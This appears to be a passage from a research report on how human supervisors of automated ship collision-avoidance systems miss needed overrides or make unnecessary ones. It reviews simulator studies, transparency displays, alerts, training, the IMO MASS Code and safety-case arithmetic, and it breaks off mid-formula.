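Überlingen does suggest that an unnecessary intervention at sea is likely to be dangerous when it cancels a manoeuvre another ship is relying on. Like aircraft, ships following the COLREGs rely on each other to manoeuvre as expected. In the crossing example, the ferry keeps its course because its crew expects the cargo ship to turn to starboard and pass behind. A supervisor who cancels this turn halfway and tries to pass ahead could surprise the ferry's crew just as they decide to act themselves. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that automated ships that respond to a collision risk differently from people may confuse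 human crews. An automated turn that a supervisor suddenly replaces with a different manoeuvre could be even more confusing.

### Two needless overrides in the fjord

In the Storfjorden simulator test, students intervened unnecessarily at least seven times. Two of these interventions ended in a *close-quarters situation*, dangerously near another vessel, without the students noticing. If no others did, the rate was at most two in seven. At that rate, the 95 unnecessary interventions in the example above would lead to 27 close-quarters situations, more than the number of missed interventions. This estimate is pessimistic because the encounters were deliberately difficult, the students were new to the system, and a close-quarters situation is not a collision.

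But the missed interventions in this test were fairly harmless, since none of the poor plans would have led to a collision. In the only ship experiment that scored both errors, the unnecessary interventions may well have been more dangerous than the missed ones. The result could easily have been the opposite with a different set of plans, including some in which the system had failed to detect a boat.

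The two students' failure to notice also matters for measuring H_unneeded at sea, because unnecessary interventions will look safer than they are if supervisors report only the problems they notice.

### How much credit does a supervisor deserve?

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It often treats an accident as something that happens only when several barriers fail in turn, and gives each barrier credit for the share of faults that it stops. For a supervisor, that share is the sensitivity:

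Reduction in harm from unsound plans = 1 / (1 − sensitivity)

A supervisor who misses 40% of unsound plans lets 20 out of 50 through, so the harm falls only by a factor of 2.5. Engineers usually want much more from a safety barrier. The lowest grade in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk from functions that rarely have to act.

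A tenfold reduction would require a sensitivity of 90%. If the supervisor reached that only by overriding more readily, specificity would fall to 60%, which means 380 unnecessary interventions per 1,000 encounters. A safety case should subtract the harm these interventions cause from the credit it gives the supervisor.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation considers a failure "extremely improbable" if its probability is one in a billion. If a supervisor stops 60% of faults, the software could fail two and a half times as often and still meet that target. It would therefore need to be almost as reliable as it would without a supervisor.

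The factor of 2.5 also assumes that the faults a supervisor misses are, on average, as harmful as the ones they catch. Suppose that 10 of the 50 faults are grave, with a harm of 100 each, and 40 are mild, with a harm of 1 each, for a total of 1,040. A supervisor who catches 9 grave faults and 21 mild ones leaves a harm of 119, which reduces the total by a factor of almost 9. One who catches 3 grave faults and 27 mild ones leaves 713, a reduction by a factor of only about 1.5. Both supervisors have a sensitivity of 60%. It would be rash to assume that supervisors at sea resemble the first, since a radar's failure to detect a boat is both grave and easy to miss.

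### When both barriers fail for the same reason

Multiplying the failure rates of two barriers is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose that one encounter in five takes place in fog, and that fog makes things harder for both the software and the supervisor:

| | Encounters | Unsound plans | Share the supervisor misses | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 800 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
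| Fog | 200 | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 56% | 15.6 |

If a tester gave supervisors the same mix of weather but spread the unsound plans evenly across it, the supervisors would miss 30% of those plans. A safety case based on this figure would predict 8.4 missed interventions per 1,000 encounters. The real number is almost twice as high, because most faults occur when the supervisor is least able to see them. The supervisor reduces faults by a factor of 1.8, compared with the 3.3 expected from the test.

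A supervisor who relies on the same radar picture as the software shares its blind spots, even in good weather. Reliable automation can also create dependence by encouraging people to look away. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

For these reasons, it helps to have another barrier behind the supervisor. In the F-16 case that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the student pilot passed out. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and told him three times over the radio to recover, but only the automatic system could take control. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

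Engineers build such a system separately from the main controller and can check that it works without proving that the main controller is safe. On a ship, a backup like this would reduce the harm of missed interventions without requiring supervisors to override more often. But it would need its own means of detecting other vessels, or it would miss the same ones as the main system.

How much reduction is enough depends on what the system is compared with. Vasanthan and colleagues write that a new ship design must usually be at least as safe as a conventional one, but that it is hard to establish how safe human navigators are. A 2.5-fold reduction could therefore be more than enough for very good software but far too little for mediocre software, and either would be difficult to prove.

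### What the IMO code expects of supervisors

The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, relies heavily on human supervision. According to the adopted text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the crew and remote operators in charge of an automated ship "should always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome of the task. A supervisor who misses 40% of unsound plans falls well short of this standard.

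Several other provisions affect how often supervisors make each error, or how much harm the errors do:

| What the Code asks for | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Override controls that are simple, immediate and independent of the system they control | Fewer overrides that come too late |
| Watch duties designed to keep people attentive | Fewer missed interventions |
| Where practicable, only one alert per situation, with enough information to choose an action | Fewer errors of both kinds |
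| Avoidance manoeuvres that don't create another intolerable risk | A lower base rate |
| Independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk | Less harm from each missed intervention |

The Code also says that designers should consider foreseeable events that could make several systems fail at once, and should verify that the protective measures in their risk assessment are effective. If they count the supervisor as one of these measures, they would presumably have to test how many faults supervisors catch. However, the Code sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and it does not list operators' error rates among the things the verification plan should consider.

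One of the protective layers is a *fallback state*, a predefined state that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within the conditions it was designed for. This could help if a sensor visibly fails, but not with the undetected fishing boat, because the software would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Workload is also considered to some extent. If a control centre approved to run one ship takes on a second, the national authority may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. Remote operators need at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. The master can work ashore only if nobody is on board.

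The Code remains voluntary, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms, but the COLREGs apply to automated ships whether or not a government adopts the Code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and plans for it to take effect in 2032, though its road map allows that date to change if the new code isn't mature enough.

Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" in which it will collect data from ships that use the voluntary Code. These ships should keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both the automated decisions and any remote operation. If governments used these logs to count harmless errors as well as accidents, they could begin to estimate the harm from missed interventions and from unnecessary ones. They would still need experts to judge which manoeuvres were sound.

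## Does showing the system's reasoning reduce missed interventions?

Under the MASS Code, supervisors are expected to interpret the system's output and verify its decisions. To do this, they need to see what the system has detected, what it plans to do and why, so several research groups have designed displays that show this. Navigators understand the system better with these displays, but they may still fail to stop a bad plan. There is little evidence from ships that the displays reduce missed interventions.

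### What a supervisor could spot

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes a radar display that adds information in layers. The designers started with the system's decision, because supervisors probably want to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. They then worked backwards to the analysis and sensor data behind it.

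Suppose the supervisor of the cargo ship has seen the undetected fishing boat through a window or on a camera. Each layer would give a different clue:

| Layer | What it shows | Clue about the fishing boat |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next course and speed, and whether the ship will give way | The track leads towards the boat |
| Analysis | The most dangerous vessel in red, other important vessels in orange, and the directions in which the ship can manoeuvre | The boat isn't highlighted, and the way towards it is marked as clear |
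| Sensor data | A green circle around every detected vessel, with its type, and the status of the sensors | The boat has no circle |

Only the missing circle shows that the system hasn't detected the boat. Without that layer, the lack of highlighting could also mean that the system detected the boat and judged it unimportant. None of the layers help a supervisor who hasn't seen the boat, because the display looks the same whether the water is empty or the radar has missed something.

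Planning errors are easier to spot. If the system detects the ferry correctly but plans to turn across its bow, the supervisor can see the mistake from the planned track alone.

A display could also help supervisors who recognise a bad plan but don't know what to do instead. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, consider it important both that the system's decisions are clear and that alternative decisions are easy to carry out.

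### How a clear display could make things worse

A planned track that curves behind a ferry looks like good seamanship whether or not there is a fishing boat in the way. If a clear display makes supervisors more confident in every plan, it will reduce unnecessary interventions but increase missed ones. This would be a form of automation bias, consistent with the passive decision-making that Madsen and colleagues observed in their 2025 experiment.

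*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, includes two results from other industries that support this concern. In one, airline pilots had to check a flight planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft, and they checked less when the planner showed more of its reasoning. They may have found the answers they needed in the display, or they may have been too easily persuaded by it.

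In the other, by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed operators supervised software that was starting up a simulated nuclear plant. Separate screens showing the software's activities made the operators worse at noticing when the process deviated from normal. The review suggests that they struggled to watch the plant and the software at the same time and that the extra screens drew their attention. On a ship, a supervisor reading about the system's reasoning is likewise not looking out of the window at the fishing boat.

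### Better understanding, slower reading

The main ship experiment on these layers is *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024). In it, 34 navigators interpreted information from an automated collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The researchers' design, published a year earlier, defined a complex situation as one where obstacles ruled out some of the ship's possible manoeuvres. The experiment also used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

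More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed navigators down, but transparency cancelled out its effect on level 2 awareness, which here meant understanding the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in using these displays when time is short. The delay would matter most to someone responsible for several ships at once.

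There is no sign that the navigators ever had to reject a wrong manoeuvre. Their task was to interpret what the system showed them, and the researchers had left technical failures out of the traffic situations. A preliminary test of the displays with two navigators focused on how they thought the system would solve the conflict rather than how they would solve it themselves.

A test of whether navigators understand the system's plan can give full marks to someone who would miss a necessary intervention. A navigator who reports that the cargo ship will turn to starboard and pass behind the ferry has understood the plan correctly, even if the turn leads towards a fishing boat that neither the navigator nor the system has noticed.

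According to Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the experiment showed effects on awareness and task performance, but not on workload. The effect on performance appears to be the slower comprehension, not better decisions about when to intervene. A 2026 book chapter by the same four researchers probably doesn't add a new experiment, because it shares its title with their paper in the proceedings of the Royal Institution of Naval Architects' *Human Factors 2024*.

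### Why this manoeuvre and not that one?

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An answer to that question is called a *contrastive explanation*. Jose and colleagues generate these explanations from the penalties their planner uses to choose a track.

They compare the chosen track τ* with another track τ′, such as the original route. For each type of penalty f in the set of all penalties F, they check whether the chosen track does better in situation S:

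F_exp = {f ∈ F : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′)}

The software picks the penalty in this set with the largest difference, f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*), as the explanation. Because a penalty score means little to a navigator, the software translates it into something more familiar, such as the closest distance to another vessel or the number of a COLREG rule, and inserts this into a prepared sentence.

The supervisor sees one comparison with the original route and another with an alternative manoeuvre. To find the alternative, the software takes all candidate tracks of a certain kind, such as turns to port or tracks at reduced speed, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty.

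Here is how this could work for the cargo ship and the ferry, with invented penalties:

| Penalty | Planned turn, 40° to starboard | Original course | Alternative turn, 40° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Departure from the set course | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Change from the previous command | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 150 | 90 |

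Compared with the original course, the planned turn lowers the collision-risk penalty by 90 points and the COLREGs penalty by 50. The collision-risk reduction is larger, so the explanation cites the distance to the ferry, which is 0.8 nautical miles instead of zero. The turn to port would also clear the ferry by about 0.8 nautical miles, but the ship would cross ahead of it. Compared with the turn to port, the planned turn lowers only the COLREGs penalty, so the explanation cites Rule 15.

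Explanations like these could expose a badly set penalty. Suppose the penalty for leaving the set course is much too high, so the system plans to turn only 10 degrees and pass the ferry at 0.2 nautical miles. If the supervisor compares this with a 40-degree turn, the explanation will be that the 10-degree turn stays closer to the original course. Most navigators would see that this is a poor reason to pass so close.

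But the explanations can't reveal the undetected fishing boat. The planner has no data on the boat, so the boat adds nothing to any penalty, and both explanations are the same as they would be if it weren't there. They are also true, since the turn does avoid the ferry and comply with Rule 15, so they are more likely to reassure the supervisor.

The explanation also leaves out the chosen track's disadvantages, because F_exp contains only the penalties on which that track does better. Someone deciding whether to override the system would want to know the strongest point against its plan, which the software could find by reversing the inequality.

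### What four officers made of the explanations

The four officers who tried these explanations accepted 12 of 16 proposed manoeuvres and declined four. These decisions can't show whether the explanations reduced missed interventions, because there were no agreed correct decisions to check them against and no trials without explanations for comparison.

The officers generally liked the explanations and found them useful for understanding the system. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and they reported a higher workload. One officer "didn't pay much attention to the explanations" in the first trial because the track was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could be useful, and even speed up reactions, when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

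One officer said the comparison with an alternative had made it easier to accept the manoeuvre in the third trial. The other three declined the manoeuvre. If they were right to decline, the explanation helped produce a missed intervention, and if they were wrong, it helped prevent an unnecessary one.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, which might make the explanations better at exposing faults. A supervisor who has seen the fishing boat could ask why the ship isn't slowing down. The answer would probably cite the ferry or the loss of speed and leave out the boat, warning the supervisor that the system may have missed it. If the software chooses the alternative, this question may never come up. One officer thought alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision.

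### An aid that was sometimes wrong

Researchers can test whether a display reduces missed interventions only if the system is sometimes wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two online experiments of this kind, in which psychology students used a simplified ship simulation and a decision aid called Caskade.

The students watched their own ship and another ship approach each other on a screen. After 16 seconds, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre, and afterwards received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules. They knew that Caskade was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

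In the first experiment, 72 students each faced 40 encounters, of which 32 required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of these. The students had read beforehand that it took account of passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade was wrong in eight of the 32 encounters, and half of the students also saw how confident it was in each recommendation. (This is the same experiment that Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, had reported earlier, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

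Following correct advice corresponds to a correct non-intervention, and rejecting wrong advice to a correct intervention. The table gives both rates, with d′ calculated from the group averages:

| Group | Followed correct turn advice (specificity) | Rejected wrong turn advice (sensitivity) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 72% | 32% | 0.12 |
| Experiment 2, no confidence rating | 75% | 49% | 0.63 |
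| Experiment 2, with confidence rating | 76% | 39% | 0.44 |

In these results, specificity was 26 to 40 points higher than sensitivity, an asymmetry that the Storfjorden test did not find. But the students could barely tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 70% of all recommendations at random will have a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%, which is close to the results of the first experiment. The gap therefore mostly reflects a general tendency to follow the aid. Experienced navigators might do much better.

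The confidence rating did not help the students reject wrong advice. Those who saw it followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points fewer missed interventions with the rating to 26 points more. The rating is therefore unlikely to have greatly reduced missed interventions, and it could have increased them.

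The rating did contain useful information. Caskade's confidence was 65–69% on the 12 hardest encounters, where it was wrong five times, and 75–80% on the nine easiest, where it was always right. A student who rejected every recommendation rated below 70% would have caught five of the eight errors (63%) and still followed 17 of the 24 correct recommendations (71%). This rule would have given much higher sensitivity than the students achieved, with only slightly lower specificity.

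Students may have made no use of the rating because it understated how much Caskade's reliability varied. The rating fell by only about 10 points between the easiest and hardest encounters, while Caskade's error rate rose from zero to 41%. A rating of 67% also gives no indication of why a particular recommendation might be wrong. Students in both groups followed the aid less on harder problems, so they may already have had some sense of when to doubt it.

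### Did explaining the aid beforehand work better?

Pharmer and colleagues are more positive about the explanation that students received before the task. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues, Caskade ignored the collision rules, which generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The new version took the rules into account, and the students knew this. They followed 72% of turn recommendations, up from 66%, and 68% of wrong advice, down from 85%.

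If the explanation caused these changes, it reduced both unnecessary and missed interventions. But the aid had also changed, the participants were different people, and each saw only four wrong recommendations in the new experiment. A fair test would give two groups the same aid and explain it to only one.

It is also unclear how bad the wrong advice was. When students in the second experiment rejected it, the ships passed about 21 pixels apart on the screen, compared with 56 to 58 pixels when the students followed it. If these figures are right, overriding Caskade's mistakes made a collision more likely. They may be wrong, because Caskade's errors came on problems where turning left or right should have led to fairly similar distances. The published compliance rates for wrong advice are also inconsistent, since the overall rate of 57% is higher than the rate for either left turns (46%) or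 right turns (54%).

Rejecting correct advice had clearer drawbacks. In the first experiment, students who followed a correct recommendation to turn passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels, compared with 32 for those who rejected it. However, students who rejected correct advice to stay on course passed farther away than those who followed it; these unnecessary interventions were inefficient but not dangerous.

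In the first experiment, the correlation between students' trust in the aid and their compliance with it was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. A display that changes supervisors' trust ratings may therefore change their decisions much less than it changes their trust.

### How often do researchers test wrong plans?

Showing the system's reasoning does not reduce missed interventions very often. In six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022, people only watched the automation and never had to intervene. In another six, they responded to its proposals, and in the remaining five they supervised it and took over when necessary. None of the experiments involved ships.

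The most relevant experiments are those in which people accept or reject a system's proposals. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), for example, volunteers directed unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that was designed to be wrong on some missions, so the researchers could measure how often volunteers correctly rejected its proposals. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, three experiments found that transparency made people better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. Another three found no difference in decision accuracy, and none found a decline.

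This is the best evidence that transparency can reduce missed interventions, and a good reason to keep trying it. But 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the results were reported too inconsistently for the reviewers to combine them statistically. Also, someone choosing a vehicle for a mission may have everything needed to check the system's proposal on the screen, unlike someone watching a ship.

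Many studies report only overall accuracy, which can hide an increase in missed interventions. In the second Caskade experiment, students who didn't see the confidence rating made the right choice about turn advice 68% of the time. A display that persuaded them to follow every recommendation would have raised their accuracy to 75%, even though they would have missed every error in the advice.

The same problem affects larger summaries. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment in which students chose between unmanned vehicles, cites earlier work by the same researchers in which transparency moderately improved accuracy in using automation, by 0.43 standard deviations. Pharmer and colleagues report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency improved accuracy but also made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence helps when the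 automation is right but leads to missed interventions when it is wrong.

Researchers studying ships have focused more on designing displays than on counting errors. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, cover 100 studies on autonomous and remotely operated vessels published up to March 2025. They list unnecessary, missed and badly timed takeovers as errors remote operators can make. They also report that transparency layers don't consistently improve situation awareness, and that many proposed displays have not progressed beyond concepts or simulations. Their recommendations include trials at several sites that measure how promptly operators take over and how often they act unsafely.

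Research on cars has a similar gap. *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), a Virginia Tech thesis, states that researchers had not fully examined how transparency affects drivers when the system is unreliable.

Transparency may therefore reduce missed interventions in some tasks, but nobody has shown that it does for people supervising ships. Better awareness and favourable ratings from navigators don't show that they would miss fewer interventions. A convincing trial would give navigators sound and unsound plans, with and without the display, and include some vessels that the system has failed to detect. If navigators varied as much as the students in the second Caskade experiment and each saw eight unsound plans, researchers would need about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point reduction in missed interventions.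 Testing the same navigators both with and without the display would probably require fewer people.

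## What else reduces missed interventions, and at what price?

Displays are one way to help supervisors stop unsound manoeuvres. Designers can also sound an alarm earlier, monitor whether the supervisor is looking, change the controls, or build a system that needs stopping less often. Employers can train supervisors to expect faults.

Some of these measures only make people readier to override, which predictably leads to more unnecessary interventions. Suppose 5% of encounters need an override. If the supervisor with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% moved to a neutral threshold, there would be about 13 more unnecessary interventions for each extra fault caught. If better discrimination instead raised d′ from 1.53 to 2 and specificity stayed at 90%, missed interventions would fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 encounters with no increase in unnecessary ones.

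### Why earlier warnings are less accurate

A collision alarm depends on a prediction of where both ships will be, and small errors in measured speed and course cause position errors that grow with time. The other ship may also change course or speed.

Suppose an alarm sounds when the software predicts that another ship will pass within 0.5 nautical miles. In a real conflict the true distance would be zero, and in a harmless encounter it would be one nautical mile, always on the same side. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the prediction error grows by 0.05 nautical miles for each minute of notice. The bell-curve model then gives these results:

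| Notice | d′ of the alarm | Missed conflicts, and also false alarms | False alarms if the alarm may miss only 2.3% of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 31% | 84% |

A late alarm is more accurate, but useless to someone who can't act on it in time. The master mariners surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues thought they would need almost three minutes in an emergency. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on remote supervision of ships in which people did worse with three vessels than with one. Having 20 seconds of notice instead of 60 also materially affected how well they took over.

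More notice therefore prevents late overrides, but it doesn't help supervisors tell sound plans from unsound ones. It also causes more false alarms, which can prompt unnecessary interventions or teach people to ignore the alarm. A designer could reduce these effects with a quiet early notice followed by a firm alarm once the prediction has improved. Neither signal would help with the fishing boat, because the software hasn't detected it.

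### An alert that reduced both kinds of override

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that an extra alert increased missed interventions, though they had expected it to reduce them. Their 24 participants played remote operators who watched videos from three, five, seven or nine automated road vehicles. When a vehicle got stuck, they had to assign it to another operator, who would in theory help it.

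Each video had a coloured border that was green while the vehicle was moving and turned amber once the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. In each 15-minute trial, the researchers withheld the amber alert for one vehicle's last stop. Half of these stops required an intervention.

The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, as the paper's subtitle states, but missed interventions rose. Both changes were statistically significant. They fit a higher threshold for intervening, and there is no sign that the alert helped participants tell when intervention was needed.

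The meaning of the colours may explain this. Participants had learned that amber meant the vehicle had stopped but probably only for a while, so it was closer to reassurance than to a warning. When the researchers withheld it, the border stayed green, which meant the vehicle was not stationary, even though participants could see that it was. This contradiction gave them good reason to suspect a fault, so the experiment may have measured the effect of a broken display as much as the effect of an alert.

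Bogg and Birrell instead think that the alert weakened the pull people feel to act when a situation stays unresolved. As evidence, they found that participants were much more likely to intervene in longer stops (a correlation of 0.83). This pull is the reverse of omission bias, perhaps because intervening here only meant passing the vehicle to somebody else. A supervisor who must personally steer a ship has more reason to hesitate.

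The comparison is also rough because each person saw only two stops of each kind without the alert, always at the end of a vehicle's video. The stops without the alert that needed help were not matched with similar stops that had it.

Text messages from the vehicles influenced participants more than the colours did. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when there was no such request. People who follow the messages this closely will do well when the vehicle's diagnosis is right. Bogg and Birrell recommend sending a confirming message when the vehicle is performing as expected and no message when this is uncertain. That could work for a vehicle that can detect when it has reached its limits, but a ship heading towards a boat it had not detected would still send the confirming message.

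### Stepping in when the pilot isn't looking

An alarm could annoy people less if it sounded only when they had missed something. Dehais, Ladouce and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Passive Reactive Brain-Computer Interface*, tried this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. While flying and working through checklists, the pilots had to watch a radar screen for aircraft on a collision course. They had six seconds to notice an aircraft once it reached the centre of the screen.

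A pattern flickered behind the radar. When someone pays attention to such a pattern, their visual cortex produces a matching electrical response, which a headset of electrodes can pick up. The software turned this response into a score from 0 to 1. If the score stayed below 0.1 for the whole six seconds, the software inferred that the pilot had missed the collision. It then displayed an orange alert and simulated an automatic avoidance manoeuvre.

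The researchers checked the software's inferences against recordings of where the pilots had looked:

| 203 collision events | Pilot looked at the radar | Pilot did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Software inferred that the pilot was paying attention | 142 | 8 |
| Software inferred a lapse and stepped in | 9 | 44 |

The pilots failed to look in 52 of the 203 events (26%). The software intervened in 44 of these but not in the other eight (4% of all events). The tradeoff was that it also intervened in nine of the events in which the pilots were looking (6%).

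This measure compensates for pilots' lapses without adding many needless activations, but it doesn't change how well they judge a situation or how readily they act. People can also look at a hazard and still fail to deal with it. The Swedish drivers who crashed in the experiments by Victor and colleagues were looking at the obstacle, so a monitor of this kind would have classified them as attentive.

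All 203 events were also real conflicts on the radar, so the test can't show how often the software would manoeuvre when there was no danger. The study had no comparison group without the system, and Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that pilots might come to rely on it too much. An eye tracker provided the reference answers, so it might be enough without the electrodes.

### Training people to expect faults

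*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) reports a test of training that was part of Chan's second simulator study, in which an autopilot followed a drifting gyrocompass. Just before the exercise, half of the 60 seafarers watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, automation bias and complacency. The other half watched one of the same length about autopilots, electronic charts and radar.

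| Stage reached | Behavioural video (30 people) | Technical video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault and called the captain | 15 | 3 |
| Switched the autopilot to the backup gyrocompass | 5 | 3 |
| Completed the correct diagnosis | 2 | 1 |

Half of the behavioural group recognised the fault, compared with a tenth of the technical group. This 40-point difference (95% confidence interval roughly 19 to 61 points) is unlikely to be due to chance. Experience mattered less than the type of video, as cadets who had seen the behavioural video did not differ significantly from qualified officers who had seen the technical one.

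But the advantage had almost disappeared by the next step. All three people in the technical group who recognised the fault also switched to the backup compass, but only five of the 15 in the behavioural group did. The video seems to have made people more suspicious without helping them work out what was wrong. That would lower their threshold, which normally leads to more unnecessary interventions, but nobody counted those because every exercise contained the fault.

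A video about complacency shown immediately before a simulator exercise is also a strong hint that the automation is about to fail. In the road experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues, where hazards recurred over many clips, a written warning that people overlook rare events made no significant difference. The seafarers' advantage might likewise fade over weeks of uneventful watches. The seafarer study had no untrained group, so it is possible that the technical video made people perform worse.

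Another kind of training gives people practice with actual faults. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the relevant data, though still not all of it, before following the aid's advice. This is encouraging because checking gives people better evidence, which should improve discrimination as well as caution, but it also takes time.

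The seafaring study recommends short courses in which students face a variety of system failures. Such a course should also include many exercises in which nothing is wrong, because otherwise students could pass by overriding the system every time.

### A button that means "yes, now"

Approval mode prevents missed interventions caused by silence, because the ship carries out no plan until the supervisor approves it. Suppose a supervisor fails to respond in 300 of 1,000 encounters, and 5% of the system's plans are unsound. In veto mode, the ship would carry out all 300 plans unchecked, including 15 unsound ones. Approval mode would block those 15, but also the 285 sound ones. If most of the sound plans were needed to avoid a real conflict, approval mode would be far more dangerous than veto mode.

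Requiring supervisors to respond to each plan doesn't ensure that they think about it. A supervisor who has accepted the last 50 plans may accept the next one out of habit.

A smaller change would be to keep veto mode and add a button that approves the manoeuvre and executes it immediately. Several students in the Storfjorden simulator test took control only because they didn't want to wait for the countdown. With this button, they could have started the proposed turn without overriding the system, which would have reduced unnecessary interventions.

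The button would not help anyone recognise an unsound plan, and it could encourage haste. One student took control after 15 seconds. If a drifting boat lay a mile along the new course, starting the turn after 15 seconds instead of 90 would move the supervisor's deadline from four minutes after the alarm to two and three-quarter minutes, leaving over a minute less to spot the boat.

An approval button would, however, record at least some of the supervisors who agreed with the plan, whereas silence in veto mode leaves no record of agreement. The idea is plausible and easy to implement, but there appears to be no direct test of how it affects missed or unnecessary interventions. A test would need to count late overrides after an early approval, as well as the unnecessary interventions the button prevents.

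### Turning where the supervisor expects it

People often intervene because a machine seems to be waiting too long to manoeuvre. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried to prevent these interventions by changing when robots turn.

The participants supervised simulated robots that drove back and forth across a screen full of obstacles. A robot detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time. Otherwise, it would crash unless the participant removed the obstacle. Participants couldn't see what a robot had detected, so they had to infer it from the robot's movements.

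Beforehand, each participant had watched robots drive towards an obstacle and marked the moment when they would step in. The researchers described each of these moments x by a safety value V(x), which falls to zero at the point where a robot can no longer be sure of avoiding the obstacle. They then estimated the participant's personal margin from p such moments:

μ = (1/p) × [V(x₁) + V(x₂) + … + V(xₚ)]

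People also differ in how sharply they think a robot can turn, so the software tried several versions of V, each based on a different turning ability, and kept the one that best fit the participant's choices. In the main task, robots with the "learned" margin began to avoid an obstacle at about the point where that participant would start to worry.

| When the robots turned | Needless removals per trial |
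|---|---|
| At the last safe moment (standard margin) | 12.5 |
| At the participant's own margin (learned) | 7.3 |
| As if every obstacle were twice its real size (conservative) | 4.7 |

The learned margin cut needless removals by 42%. The conservative margin, which required no learning, cut them by 63%, though the difference between the two was not significant. The drawback was a longer route around the obstacles.

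In principle this measure improves discrimination, because a robot that always turns before the supervisor would worry has probably missed the obstacle if it hasn't turned by then. At sea, if a cargo ship always starts to turn at least two miles from a small boat, a supervisor who sees a boat a mile and a half ahead and no turn has good evidence that the system hasn't detected it, and still has time to act. The Swedish drivers had no such evidence until about three seconds before impact.

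Missed interventions might therefore fall too, but McPherson and colleagues report only needless interventions. Their experiment had just 12 participants, and the points penalty for a crash was only twice that for removing an obstacle. There may also be a limit to how early a ship should turn, since participants in Song and colleagues' study trusted an automated ship less when it acted much too early.

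### An autopilot that avoids threats itself

Giving the automation more of the safety work leaves the supervisor with fewer chances to miss something. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, tested this with 28 non-pilots. In a flight simulator, each person searched a stretch of sea for enemy ships while an autopilot flew the aircraft. Flying within range of an enemy's weapons damaged the aircraft.

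One version of the autopilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. The other avoided them by itself, using a *control barrier function*. Let h be the distance to the edge of a ship's weapons range. The autopilot must keep the rate at which h changes above a limit that depends on h:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

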